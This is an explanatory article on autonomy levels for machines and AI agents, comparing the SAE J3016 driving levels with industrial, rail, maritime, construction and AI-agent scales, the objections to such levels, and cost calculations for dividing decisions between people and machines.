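# Autonomy levels for AI systems in industry: what conditional, high and full autonomy gain and cost

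## What an autonomy level describes

An autonomy level is a step on a scale that describes how a task is divided between a machine and people. The scale runs from a person doing the whole task to the machine doing it without human help. The levels in between differ in which decisions the machine makes and who has to act when something unexpected happens. Engineers have drawn up such scales since the 1970s, at first for undersea vehicles and later for cars, trains, mines, process plants and software. They use the scales in specifications and regulations, and to tell operators what their job is.

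The upper levels are usually called conditional, high and full autonomy. Under conditional autonomy, the machine does the whole task within stated conditions, and a person must be ready to take over on request. High autonomy is also limited to stated conditions, but the machine reaches a safe state by itself when it cannot continue the task. Under full autonomy, the machine does the whole task in any conditions in which a person could, and it needs no person.

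### Automation, autonomy and authority

Automation, in the narrow sense, carries out fixed instructions in cases that its designers foresaw, as when a conveyor belt halts because a bin is full. Autonomy begins where a machine has to choose its actions in cases that nobody fully foresaw, as when a truck plans a path around an unmapped puddle. The line is not sharp, since the truck runs a program too, but nobody worked out its response to that particular puddle beforehand.

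SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the road-vehicle standard that engineers call J3016, lists "autonomous" among the terms to avoid. Robotics researchers long used the word for systems with the "ability and authority to make decisions independently and self-sufficiently". Other people then stretched it to cover anything automated, which obscured whether a vehicle depends on outside communication for important functions. Lawyers use "autonomy" to mean self-government, but even the most advanced driving system obeys its users' commands. SAE International therefore uses "driving automation". Mining companies and software developers mostly kept using "autonomy" for much the same levels.

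In the phrase "ability and authority", ability is what a machine can do, and authority is what people let it do without asking them. The two often don't match. A program that finds better valve settings than any operator may be allowed only to print a recommendation, while a crude timer may open a gate with nobody checking. Autonomy levels mainly describe authority. *Defining AI-Native Systems* (2026), a proposal for grading software by what it may revise without people, argues that the J3016 driving levels grade a machine by the decisions it is allowed to make and by who is responsible for failure, not by intelligence. On that reading, conditional and high autonomy differ only in whether a person or the machine must recover when something goes wrong, not in driving skill. This slightly overstates the separation, because more authority does require some more ability. A machine that must recover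 by itself may need a second power supply and a second computer, which a machine with a standby driver can do without.

### The parts of a task

Suppose a truck at a mine is carrying ore from a shovel to a crusher and a rock has fallen on the haul road. Handling the rock takes sensing (a radar return from something ahead), analysis (it is a rock, half a metre high, in the path of the left wheels), decision (stop, or steer around it) and action (the brakes come on). A person or system must also do the monitoring, which means watching the road and how well the truck is coping with it. There must also be a *fallback*, the person or system that acts when the driving system reaches its limit or fails. Driving and fallback are separate abilities, so a system that can drive a whole shift may still be unable to act as its own fallback.

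The truck's *operating domain* is the set of conditions (place, weather, load, type of task) for which its maker designed it. Here that might be the mapped haul roads of one mine, in dry weather or light rain, with up to 200 tonnes on board. An *exception* is a situation that the system cannot handle, or handles wrongly, in its normal mode. Wrong handling is included because the system may not detect its own error. The truck can call for help if its software recognises that a rock is blocking the road, but it won't call if the software classifies the rock as a cloud of dust.

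An exception often leads to a *handover*, in which the machine passes control to a person. Otherwise the machine may go to a *safe state*, a condition in which waiting does little harm, such as a stopped truck or a valve at a fixed setting. Which condition is safe depends on the location. For example, a truck can safely stop in a level lay-by, but not just past a blind bend with another loaded truck behind it. Many industrial machines also have a *safety interlock*, a separate device or program that stops or limits the machine regardless of what its main controller commands. On the haul truck, this could be a brake circuit that has its own radar and shares no software with the driving system.

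### Ten steps for one decision, and four stages

An early and still widely cited scale comes from work on teleoperators, remotely controlled vehicles with cameras and mechanical arms. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) reviewed how people and computers could divide control of these vehicles underwater. Murky water and time delays made it hard to guide an arm by hand, and small computers had become cheap enough to take over parts of the work. In one demonstration program of the period, an arm unscrewed a nut by giving it half a turn, pulling, measuring the resistance, and repeating these steps if the nut still held.

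Once a computer can do that much, somebody has to settle what it may do before it consults the operator. Sheridan and Verplank proposed a scale of ten steps. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, restated them in roughly this form:

1. The person does everything and the computer gives no help.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
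3. The computer narrows the options to a few.
4. The computer suggests one option.
5. The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. The computer gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. The computer acts, and always informs the person afterwards.
8. The computer acts, and informs the person only on request.
9. The computer acts, and its program determines whether to inform the person.
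10. The computer decides everything and acts without regard to the person.

The biggest change on the scale is between steps 5 and 6. The computer needs a person's approval to act at step 5, but at step 6 it acts unless someone objects, so an operator who has left the room has in effect agreed. Steps 7 to 9 differ in how much the computer tells the person. The scale therefore combines who has the power to decide with what the computer must report, and it has no step for a computer that meets a situation it can't handle.

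It also leaves out how the computer arrived at its options. Parasuraman and colleagues split a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying out the action. Designers can automate each stage to a different extent. A control-room system may read thousands of sensors and rank the alarms by urgency while an operator still chooses and turns every valve, so automation is high in the first two stages and low in the others. Another system may measure only one temperature but open the valve itself. This is *closed-loop control*, in which the system's output changes the process without a person entering it. A single number from one to ten would describe either system badly. Researchers who compare experiments still want a single ranking, so they use *degree of automation*, an ordinal measure of how much of the sensing, analysis, decision and action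 is automatic.

The four-stage model was meant to help designers decide which functions to automate and how far. Parasuraman and colleagues argued that this choice matters because automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". For instance, it can weaken an operator's *situation awareness*, their grasp of what the system is doing, what that means and what comes next.

### The driving standard J3016

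The four stages describe only a machine that is working. J3016 adds the fallback, and most industrial scales follow its pattern. SAE International, an association of vehicle and aerospace engineers, first issued the standard in January 2014. The standard adopted most of a scale that Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute had published the year before and added full automation at the top. It defines the driving task as what a driver does in real time: steering, controlling speed, watching the road, responding to what appears on it and planning manoeuvres. Choosing where and when to go is not part of the task, so even the top level leaves that choice to people.

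At Level 0 a person drives, perhaps with warnings or momentary help from the vehicle. At Level 1, driver assistance, the system handles either steering or speed for a sustained stretch. At Level 2, partial automation, it handles both, but the driver still has to watch the road and step in without being prompted. From Level 3 upward the system does the whole driving task while it is switched on, and the levels differ in their fallback and operating domain.

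| J3016 level | Who does the whole task? | Who is the fallback? | Is the operating domain limited? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2, assistance and partial | Person, with the system's support | Person | Yes |
| 3, conditional | System | Person, on request | Yes |
| 4, high | System | System | Yes |
| 5, full | System | System | No |

The person in a Level 3 vehicle need not watch the road, but must be able to notice and respond to a request to take over or an obvious fault such as a burst tyre. SAE International compares this with a ringing telephone, which people hear without listening for it. After the request, the system keeps driving for at least several seconds. Barbara Wendling, who chaired the committee behind the standard, said in a 2021 interview with SAE International that nobody can sensibly take over in the middle of an emergency, so a Level 3 vehicle has to manage every safety-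 and time-critical situation itself and hand over only afterwards.

Level 3 does not guarantee a safe outcome if the person does not respond. The vehicle may have a separate function that brings it to a controlled stop in its lane, but J3016 places that function outside the levels and does not require it.

Level 4 closes this gap. The system must reach a safe state (the standard's term is "minimal risk condition") every time it needs one, so the people on board may sleep. A vehicle that can pull onto a shoulder but would be stuck on a bridge without one stays at Level 3. There are no steps between levels. Wendling rejected the marketing label "Level 2-plus", arguing that a system that does the whole task except when it makes mistakes still needs an attentive driver. The standard allows one exception at the top of the scale. If a rare catastrophe disables the driving system itself, such as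 the loss of backup power after the main supply has failed, the vehicle may stop where it is.

Level 5 removes the limits on the operating domain, so the system must handle any road conditions that a typically skilled driver could manage. In a white-out or on a flooded road, it too pulls over and waits.

The fallback is harder to classify when the person involved is remote. A *remote supervisor* watches or helps several machines from afar. J3016 distinguishes remote assistance, in which the person sends advice or a new path and the system does the driving, from remote driving, in which the person steers and brakes in real time. Wendling classifies a driverless vehicle blocked by a double-parked one as Level 4 if someone in the operations centre sends it instructions for passing, and as Level 3 if someone drives it past with a joystick. The standard itself looks more lenient, since one of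 its examples is a Level 4 delivery vehicle that parks itself after a failure and then returns to its yard under a remote driver's control. The level seems to depend on whether the machine needs the person to become safe or only to get moving again, and by that test the joystick case could be either Level 3 or Level 4.

A level number means little unless the operating domain is also given. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have run at Level 4 for decades because barriers keep out unexpected obstacles. A Level 3 system for open roads, mixed traffic and bad weather is much harder to build. SAE International therefore treats the levels as names for different arrangements and does not rank them by merit or sophistication.

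The manufacturer assigns a system's level based on its design because, according to SAE International, no complete set of tests could establish the level. A Level 5 system that fails on one road does not drop to Level 4, and a prototype with a safety driver keeps the level of its intended design. At Level 3, a person who has fallen asleep is still officially the fallback. The levels are therefore useful for assigning duties, but they are not evidence that the machine or the person performs as the design assumes.

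The 2021 text is still current. SAE International dates the latest revision to 30 April 2021, and the technically equivalent *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), is still in its first edition. A replacement is in preparation under a project ISO opened in August 2023. In September 2026, the British standards catalogue listed ISO's 2021 edition as current but under review.

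*Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (2026) adapts the structure of the driving levels to business information systems in which *AI agents* act. These agents are systems built on a language model that carry out multi-step tasks with software tools. In this version, the range of cases for which a policy is valid replaces road and weather conditions, and a rollback to a stable state replaces a stop at the roadside.

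### The haul truck at four levels

J3016 covers only roads open to the public, which excludes a mine's haul road, but the same questions apply there. Suppose the rock lies on a narrow ramp just past a bend, and a second loaded truck is following two minutes behind.

With assistance, the truck holds its speed and its lane while a driver sits in the cab. The driver sees the rock, decides to stop, brakes, and radios the truck behind. The system never prompts the driver to do any of this. If the driver is looking at a phone, the truck hits the rock at its set speed unless an interlock or an emergency brake stops it.

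Under conditional autonomy, the driver becomes a standby operator, who may be filling in the shift log. The system detects the rock and brakes, because nobody else could react in time. It finds no permitted path past the rock, and the ramp is a bad place to wait, so it sounds an alert for the operator to step in. The operator did not see the approach and must work out why the truck has stopped before deciding what to do, perhaps backing the truck into a lay-by. If nobody responds, the truck stays on the ramp while the second truck approaches. A careful builder would add a function to warn the second truck, but conditional autonomy does not itself include one.

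With high autonomy, the cab can be empty. The system detects the rock, brakes, warns the following truck, backs into the lay-by and sets the parking brake without waiting for a person to respond. It then messages a remote supervisor, who looks at the camera picture and either approves a path around the rock or sends a loader to clear it. If nobody answers, the truck stays in the lay-by. No one is in danger, but the ore does not move, and after a while other trucks queue at the shovel. The truck would also park in heavy rain, which is outside its operating domain, even if a good driver could have carried on.

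A fully autonomous truck would keep working in that rain. It would also get past the rock without approval wherever a skilled driver could. If the rock blocked the whole ramp, the truck would park in the lay-by, as it would under high autonomy, and someone would still have to clear the road. But the truck would not need a supervisor's answer to stay safe or to set off again afterwards. The mine's managers would still choose which ore to haul.

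All of this assumes that the system detects the rock. If its software instead classifies the radar return as dust, a driver using assistance may still brake in time, because that driver has a duty to watch the road. The standby operator under conditional autonomy has no such duty and receives no request to take over, and at the two higher levels there may be nobody in the cab. The remaining safeguard is the interlock, which J3016 does not really account for. Stand-alone emergency braking does not affect a vehicle's level, because it acts only for a moment, and from Level 3 upward the standard counts crash avoidance as part of the driving system. An interlock on an industrial machine is useful because it is separate from that system, with its own sensor and its own connection to the brakes, so it can stop the truck even when the driving system fails to recognize an obstacle.

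## How industries define their levels

J3016 covers only driving on public roads, so companies and regulators in other industries wrote their own scales. Many used its six level numbers and some of its level names, but they did not always keep the duties it assigns to people at each level. As a result, an operator's duties at "level 3" can differ between a mine and a refinery.

### Plants and mines

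Gamer and Isaksson proposed six levels of autonomy for industrial systems in *Autonomous systems*, a 2018 opinion piece in the house magazine of ABB, which makes robots and control systems. They start from an ordinary control loop, in which a controller senses that a motor is running too fast, determines that it should slow down and cuts the current. An autonomous system adds an outer loop to handle unforeseen events. For example, it perceives an obstruction, recognises the danger and finds a way around it. The scale has two main dimensions, the scope of the automated task and the role of the human.

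- Level 0: no autonomy, though many ordinary control loops may be running.
- Level 1: the system supports an operator's decisions, for example by locating vehicles in an underground mine.
- Level 2: the system takes control in certain situations, for a limited time, when the operator asks it to. A ship's autopilot does this on a set route while the captain stays fully responsible.
- Level 3: the system takes control in certain situations and monitors its whole environment. People "sign off" on its proposed solutions or act as the fallback.
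- Level 4: the system has full control in certain situations and learns from its past actions. A ship might dock itself while the captain at most supervises.
- Level 5: the system has full control in all situations, and there may be no people present. Gamer and Isaksson called this aspirational.

ABB draws its main dividing line between levels 2 and 3. Up to level 2 a person is in active control at all times, and from level 3 the person has at most a passive role. The driving standard J3016 has a line in the same place, but ABB's is looser, since an operator who must confirm every proposal is hardly passive. ABB's level 4 also differs from J3016. It adds learning, which J3016 does not require at any level, and leaves out the safe state, which is J3016's test for high autonomy, so a crane that always parks itself safely but never learns has no obvious place on ABB's scale.

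ABB's scale still spread. In *Autonomous systems – five years on*, Isaksson and Gamer recount that they and their colleagues presented a longer version at a conference in 2019 and published it as a journal article in 2020, extending the argument to process plants. Plattform Industrie 4.0, the German network for digital manufacturing, included ABB's levels in a June 2019 report on artificial intelligence. ABB also strongly influenced the levels of the One Sea Association, an alliance of ship-technology companies, which describes them in terms such as "eyes-on" and "hands-off".

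Isaksson and Gamer thought that some industrial systems might reach levels 4 and 5 before cars do, because mines and plants are fenced off and employ people with safety training. Their prediction is about operating domains, since a fence makes the machine's task easier without changing its level. Their 2018 example of level 3, a robot that loads explosives into drill holes, had been through two field tests in a Swedish mine. Nobody had yet tried their level 4 example, ABB's self-docking software, on a real ship.

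Definitions of the levels differed even within ABB. Wiese's *The road from automation to autonomous systems*, another article in the same magazine, applies each driving level to process plants. Wiese assigns level 1 to a single control loop that holds a temperature steady, and level 2 to a control room whose operators step in only when an alarm sounds. Gamer and Isaksson could place the same control room at level 0, because they do not count low-level control loops as autonomy. Wiese's level 3 is a plant in continuous production with only a handful of service staff on site. This definition describes staffing but does not specify who takes over when something goes wrong.

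Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of control systems, sets out a different path for refineries and chemical plants in *Symbiotic autonomy in the process industry*. At level 2, the control system runs most of production and people handle everything outside normal operation. At level 3, which Yokogawa calls semi-autonomous, some components can learn and adapt to situations they weren't programmed for, and people coordinate these components with the ordinary automation. At level 4, most subsystems run autonomously and coordinate with each other under specific conditions, and operators must take control if those conditions no longer hold. Level 5 needs no human interaction, and Yokogawa calls it highly idealised.

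Yokogawa's level 4 still relies on people to take over when needed, as does Level 3 of J3016, the driving automation scale. A buyer who knew only J3016 would expect a level 4 plant to reach a safe state without its operators.

Mining as a whole seems to have no common scale. TRL's *Connected and Autonomous Plant Autonomous Capability Framework*, a study by a British transport research company, looked for one and found only the scales of ABB and of Modular Mining, a subsidiary of the truck maker Komatsu. Modular Mining uses J3016's names. Under its conditional automation, the operator is responsible and intervenes as needed. Under high automation, responsibility passes to the vehicle, but a person still intervenes in complex functions. The top level requires the truck to outperform manual operation in all scenarios, which J3016 does not. A truck that never needed a person would therefore miss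 that level if skilled drivers still outperformed it on muddy ramps.

Factory work often mixes hand tools with computers. TRL also reproduces a 2008 scale by Frohm, Lindström, Winroth and Stahre that grades physical work and information separately, each from one to seven. A worker with a hydraulic bolt driver and a paper checklist scores four for physical work and three for information.

### Trains, ships and aircraft

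The international standard for automated urban rail, IEC 62290, grades trains by who does each job. At grade 0 a driver runs the train by sight. Grade 1 adds automatic protection, but the driver still starts and stops the train. At grade 2 the train starts and stops by itself, while the driver closes the doors and deals with disruptions. Grade 3 replaces the driver with an onboard attendant, who closes the doors and deals with disruptions. At grade 4 the system does all of these jobs.

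TRL notes that the grades do not mention an operating domain. The domain hardly needs stating, because a metro train cannot leave its track. This restriction also helps explain why every grade is already in service somewhere. Under J3016's test, a grade 4 train has high rather than full autonomy, since it can run only on its own line. For someone planning staffing, though, knowing who closes the doors is probably more useful than knowing whether the train's autonomy is classed as high or full.

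The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, set out four degrees of autonomy when it reviewed how its treaties would apply to autonomous ships. IMO's *Autonomous shipping* defines them as follows. At degree one, some processes are automated and may run unsupervised at times, but seafarers on board operate the ship and are ready to take control. At degree two, people control the ship from another location, and seafarers on board can take over. At degree three, people control the ship remotely with no seafarers on board. At degree four, the ship's operating system makes decisions and determines actions by itself.

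These degrees mix what the machine does with where the people are. A crewless ship that someone steers with a joystick from an office is at degree three even if none of its decisions are automated. IMO described the order as non-hierarchical in 2018 and noted that a ship could operate at more than one degree during a single voyage.

The four degrees served their purpose but then lost importance. In May 2026, IMO adopted the MASS Code, a voluntary code for autonomous and remotely controlled cargo ships, and Shipping Australia (2026) wrote soon afterwards that the code had "already moved on" from the degrees. Kasimatis explained in *What IMO's MASS Code means for remote control and autonomy at sea*, written for DNV, a company that certifies ships, that the code applies to individual functions as well as whole ships. A ship could therefore navigate autonomously while people ashore handle other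 functions. The case for approving each design must cover its operating limits and fallback arrangements.

According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human crew* (2026), a ship is autonomous if its makers designed and verified its technology to control actions without human intervention, but the code also requires human oversight. Friedman (2026), in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, a legal analysis based on an advanced draft, doubts that a completely autonomous function can exist under both rules. The conflict is smaller if oversight means only that someone can intervene, not that someone must take part in each decision. Even this looser requirement would rule out a ship that nobody could override.

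The meaning of "full" autonomy varies, as does that of "conditional". The National Academies' *Leveraging Unmanned Systems for Coast Guard Missions* (2020) quotes a definition under which a fully autonomous craft completes its mission without human intervention "within a defined scope", which would be high autonomy under J3016.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has three levels for AI, each divided in two: assistance to a person, teamwork between a person and the AI, and advanced automation. In the lower half of advanced automation, a person keeps limited authority and acts when alerted. Nobody supervises the AI in the upper half.

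Air traffic researchers had already defined levels in much finer detail. In 2012 Save and Feuerberg, working in the European programme SESAR, gave a separate scale to each of the four stages that Parasuraman and colleagues had distinguished. As TRL describes it, their taxonomy has six steps for acquiring information, six for analysing it, seven for deciding and nine for acting. It deliberately has no overall level, but it excludes some combinations of steps. For instance, a system that makes decisions without informing the controller must also be able to start the resulting actions. SESAR later condensed the taxonomy into six levels for readers who were not automation experts.

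The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, instead adapted J3016 for drones. The one real difference is at the two highest levels, where the association lists the fallback as the system or a human mission commander, while J3016 lists only the system. TRL nevertheless calls the association's levels identical to the driving levels apart from wording.

### Five scores for construction machines

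Construction sites are less orderly than metros, and the machines change the ground they work on. National Highways, which runs England's main roads, commissioned TRL to devise levels for diggers, rollers and similar plant. TRL decided against a single scale, arguing that J3016 combines sensing, analysis and decision in one step, which keeps the scale simple but hides detail and ways for people and machines to share the work. Owners also refit old machines piece by piece. A digger might gain only a system that maps the ground for its operator, and a single level would barely reflect the change.

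TRL gives each machine five scores instead, which National Highways' *Connected and Autonomous Plant Autonomy Capability Levels* fits on a one-page card:

- Observe (0 to 2): a person, both, or the system alone gathers the information.
- Understand (0 to 3): the system's part grows from nothing to comparing readings with thresholds, then predicting, then learning from results.
- Decide (0 to 4): a person decides, picks from an open list, picks from a closed list, can override the system's choice, or cannot override it.
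- Act (0 to 4): a person acts alone, acts with guidance, acts within limits that the system enforces, supervises while the system acts, or has no part.
- Responsibility and fallback (0 to 2): a person monitors everything, a person steps in on request, or the system handles everything.

The last score covers both detecting that the machine has left normal operation and intervening when it has. At 0, a person does both. At 1, the system detects the problem and a person intervenes, so the person gets no request to intervene if the system misses it. The haul truck showed this weakness when it mistook a rock for dust. At 2, the system does both.

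The five scores allow 900 combinations, but many make no sense. Under TRL's rule, a person or system left out of one stage should not take part in later ones. For example, if only the driver observes the ground, the machine has no basis for restricting the driver's actions. TRL describes a compactor that scores 1, 2, 3 and 3 for the first four stages. It shares the observing with its operator, makes predictions, chooses an action that the operator can override, and carries it out under supervision. It cannot score 4 for acting while the operator can override its choice.

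Assessors must also state the operating domain, which may differ between tasks. An excavator might drive safely across a steep slope but tip over if it dug there, so it needs one domain for driving and another for digging.

When TRL presented a draft to industry workshops in late 2021, participants rated it 4 out of 5 for ease of understanding and 3.9 for usefulness. These opinions do not show whether two assessors would give the same machine the same scores.

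### AI agents

It is often most natural to grade an AI agent's autonomy by the user's role in the work. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels this way, and the user may be a person or another AI agent. The paper illustrates every level with the same agent, tools and request for a report on how generative AI has affected the US economy.

1. Operator: the user plans the work, and the agent helps when asked, for example by suggesting search terms.
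2. Collaborator: the two share the plan and divide the tasks, and the user can take over any part.
3. Consultant: the agent plans and does the work but regularly asks for the user's knowledge and preferences.
4. Approver: the agent turns to the user only when it is stuck, needs a password or wants to take an action that requires approval.
5. Observer: the agent does everything, and the user can only read its activity log or switch it off.

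The agent in this example is the same at all five levels, so developers can choose its autonomy separately from its capability. Feng and colleagues also distinguish autonomy from agency, the capacity to form an intention and act on it. An agent that can only use a calculator has little agency, but it has a lot of autonomy if it runs all day without supervision.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, stay closer to the driving scale. They adapt it into grades of autonomy, starting with a system wholly dependent on the person or organisation it serves, and complete each agent's profile with its efficacy, goal complexity and generality. AlphaGo, for example, chose its own moves but could only play Go, and an autonomy grade alone would not show that limit. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel worry that without such distinctions, regulators would apply one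 standard to very different agents, blocking harmless ones and overlooking dangerous ones.

Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, turned the distinction between ability and authority into a company procedure. They work at the oil company ExxonMobil and give each system two ratings. Capability runs from C1, a model that returns a result when someone calls it, to C5, a system able to run an entire operation. Permission runs from A1 to A5:

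- A1, "hands on": a person does the work and calls the agent for single tasks.
- A2, "instructions on": the agent gives advice, and people take all the actions.
- A3, "eyes on": the agent acts under supervision. Each action needs approval, must be reversible, or must come with a safeguard that limits the damage.
- A4, "mind on": people set goals and limits beforehand and deal with exceptions, but do not approve individual steps.
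- A5, "mind off": people set policies, and the agent makes and carries out decisions within them.

Reviewers first rate the system's capability, which sets the maximum permission it can be given. They then consider how much harm it could do, whether its actions are reversible and who would answer for them, and lower the permission until the risk is acceptable. If the risk is still unacceptable at A1, the developers have to redesign the system.

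ExxonMobil used the procedure on two working systems. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. Its component agents are each rated C3, but together they can plan and carry out a whole repair, so the system is rated C4. ExxonMobil runs it at A3 because an unsupervised repair job could corrupt other data. The other system helps engineers who review about 20,000 oil field reports a year. It is rated C3 but is limited to giving advice (A2), because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is down a well. The two cases show that the procedure gives different results for different risks, but they come from the company that wrote the rules and cannot show that it prevents accidents.

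*Industrial Agentic AI* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) grades manufacturing agents by capability. Level 1 agents look things up and do calculations. Level 2 agents complete well-defined tasks, level 3 agents handle a whole kind of problem, such as diagnosing faults in complex equipment, and level 4 agents coordinate several processes, such as production and maintenance. Level 5 agents improve their own knowledge and strategies. People generally still confirm safety-critical operations at level 3 and supervise high-risk operations and major failures at level 4, and even level 5 agents remain under human governance. Commands to physical equipment also remain subject to its safety interlocks.

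*Data Agents* (2026) uses the same terms as the driving scale for agents that manage and analyse data, but defines them differently. At conditional autonomy, the agent builds and runs data pipelines under human supervision. At high autonomy, it works unsupervised and does not need explicit instructions, so it looks for problems to solve on its own initiative.

### What "conditional" asks of a person

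Only some of these schemes use the words "conditional", "high" and "full". For the others, the table matches levels to these terms by the duties each level assigns, and some matches are rough.

| Scheme | Conditional | High | Full | Who monitors? | Who is the fallback? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABB, Gamer and Isaksson | Level 3, limited autonomy | Level 4 | Level 5 | System from level 3 | Person at 3, unstated at 4, system at 5 |
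| Yokogawa | Level 3, semi-autonomous | Level 4, autonomous orchestration | Level 5, autonomous operation | People at 3, unstated at 4, system at 5 | Operators at 3 and 4, system at 5 |
| Modular Mining | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Unstated | Operator at 3, operator for complex functions at 4, system at 5 |
| Trains, IEC 62290 | Grade 3, driverless | Grade 4, unattended | No such grade | System from grade 3 | Attendant at 3, system at 4 |
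| Ships, IMO | Degree one, for some operations | No such degree | Degree four | Crew at one, at times nobody; unstated at four | Crew at one, unstated at four |
| Construction, TRL | Responsibility 1 | Responsibility 2 | Responsibility 2, unlimited domain | System from 1 | Person at 1, system at 2 |
| Feng and colleagues | Level 4, approver | Level 5, observer | No separate level | Agent, with a log for the user at 5 | User at 4, agent at 5 |
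| *Data Agents* | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Person at 3, agent from 4 | Unstated |
| Zheng and colleagues | A3, eyes on | A4, mind on | A5, mind off | Person at A3, nobody step by step from A4 | Person at A3 and A4, system at A5 |
| Ren and colleagues | Level 3, scenario expert | Level 4, cross-process | No clear match | People, for high-risk operations at 4 | People, for major failures at 4 |

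The conditional column covers three different jobs for the person, who may stand by, approve actions or watch the work. In J3016 the person stands by, and Modular Mining's operator and the train attendant have much the same duty. Other schemes require approval. ABB's operator signs off on a proposal, and an engineer confirms a safety-critical step for one of Ren's agents. The supervisor of a data agent watches the work as it happens, which would count as partial automation under J3016. ABB's level 3 allows either approval or standby, and ExxonMobil's A3 can involve approval, watching or both.

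The difference between needing an operator's approval and having an operator on standby matters most when the operator doesn't respond. A machine that needs approval, which is step 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, does nothing until it gets it, so an absent operator delays the work. If the operator is only on standby, the machine is already acting, and their absence may lead to an accident.

The two arrangements also need different numbers of staff. Suppose a mine has twelve drilling rigs and each proposes a new action every ten minutes. An approver would receive 72 proposals an hour, or one every 50 seconds, and would soon be approving them without much thought. If the rigs acted on their own and each asked for help twice a shift, one person could easily handle the workload, but would have to be free whenever a request came, and two rigs might ask at once. A buyer who orders "level 3"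 without saying which arrangement they mean cannot work out how many operators to hire or how quickly they must respond.

A regulator investigating an accident has a similar problem. Rules that hold "the human in a conditional system" responsible would treat an approver, who saw the proposal and accepted it, the same as a standby operator, who never chose the action and may not have known about it.

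Users of AI agents can also be confused about their role. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) cites a study by Shome and colleagues in which some participants misunderstood when they needed to take over from an agent.

### Objections to levels

The US Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, recommended in 2012 that the military stop using levels of autonomy. It argued that levels focus attention on the computer, although results depend on how the computer and its operators work together. Control also moves between them during a mission, so no single level describes the whole mission. A drone may fly itself to an area and then wait for a person to choose what to photograph. The board wanted designers to specify which decisions belong to people and which to machines in each phase. IMO's code for ships is partly similar, because it assesses individual functions.

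Even people who use levels often object to reducing autonomy to a single number. TRL gives the example of a city taxi, which can share Level 4 with an airport bus on a closed route. An alternative is to measure the share of a system's functions that run automatically. *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026) cites an international vocabulary standard that defines the degree of automation this way. (Researchers who compare experiments use "degree of automation" for a ranking.) A share is easy to calculate but gives every function equal weight, so a plant that automates 99 of its 100 functions scores 99 percent whether the remaining one is label printing or emergency shutdown.

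Separate scores are more accurate than a single level, but people have to understand and use them, and SESAR ended up summarising its four scales in one. Zheng and colleagues settled on five levels because lawyers and risk managers, as well as engineers, have to apply them. A single number causes trouble when it appears alone in a contract, but does little harm when the operating domain and the fallback appear next to it.

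Because levels are ordered, people also tend to assume that the highest is best. Yokogawa presents its levels as a step-by-step approach to autonomous operation, and Modular Mining's definition of its highest level includes performing better than human drivers. Feng and colleagues reject the assumption because more autonomy can reduce accountability and let small errors grow before anyone notices them. They recommend the operator role for high-stakes expert work, and think the risks of observer-level agents may outweigh the benefits in most cases. A scale can order levels without implying that the highest is best. Gamer and Isaksson, for instance, wrote that the right level depends on risk, benefit, liability and the maturity of the technology. But a company that uses their scale as a road map will probably still treat a lower level as unfinished work.

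Some researchers doubt that autonomy belongs on the same scale as automation. *Foundation-Model-Based Agents in Industrial Automation* (2026) summarises the view of Kaber, who defines autonomy by three conditions: viability, independence and self-governance. By this definition, adding more automatic functions does not by itself make a machine autonomous. The argument is strongest against scales that count functions and weaker against J3016, which avoids the word "autonomous" and bases its levels on who performs the driving task and the fallback.

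Wendling, the chair of the J3016 committee, defended the standard more generally in her interview with SAE International, calling it a convention that could have been different but is "at least" comprehensive and internally coherent. A convention is useful if everyone applies it the same way. Her argument therefore supports a single standard within one industry, but it is a weaker defence of the industrial scales, which reuse the same numbers for different duties.

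The remaining objection is that a level describes what the designers intended without showing that the system performs that way. J3016 acknowledges this, but Feng and colleagues propose a test for AI agents. An assessor first has the agent attempt a set of tasks alone. If it falls short of a chosen success rate, the assessor repeats the tasks with increasing help from a user. The agent's level is determined by the least help it needs to reach that rate. An outside body could then certify the highest level at which the agent may operate, and the developer would have to renew the certificate after changing the agent's tools or environment.

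The test does not quite measure autonomy as they define it, though. An agent that never asks for help but often fails would get a low level because it needs a user to succeed, even though its developers designed it to work alone and it would do so in use. A low result would therefore be a poor guide to how much an agent might do without asking.

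## Calculating how much to delegate

An autonomy level assigns duties to people and machines. Whether this division is worth its cost depends on how often the machine errs, what an error costs, how many errors a person would catch and what the person's time costs. A company that has these figures can calculate which decisions to leave to the machine and how many people it needs for the rest.

### Person, machine or both

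Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, show how to calculate whether a person or a machine should detect faults. Either can miss a real fault or raise a false alarm. The calculation uses the probability of each error for the person and for the machine, the benefits of right decisions and the losses from wrong ones, and how often faults occur. The job goes to whichever has the better expected value, meaning the average result over many cases.

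Suppose a pump develops a fault in one shift out of 1,000. A missed fault costs $50,000 and a false alarm costs $500. A technician misses 20% of faults and raises a false alarm in 1% of healthy shifts. A vibration monitor misses 5% of faults but raises a false alarm in 3% of healthy shifts. The technician's mistakes cost about $15 per shift on average and the monitor's cost about $17.50, so the technician is the better choice despite missing four times as many faults. If faults were twice as common, the technician's mistakes would cost about $25 per shift and the monitor's about $20, so the monitor would be the better choice.

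A company can also divide the cases between the machine and people. Chow worked out how to do this for pattern recognition in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). The machine may decline to classify an input at a fixed cost, and it should do so whenever its best answer has a higher expected cost. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example with two possible answers. If a wrong answer costs 1 and declining costs 0.2, the machine should answer only when it is more than 80% sure. It doesn't need an exact probability, because 88% and 96% lead to the same action.

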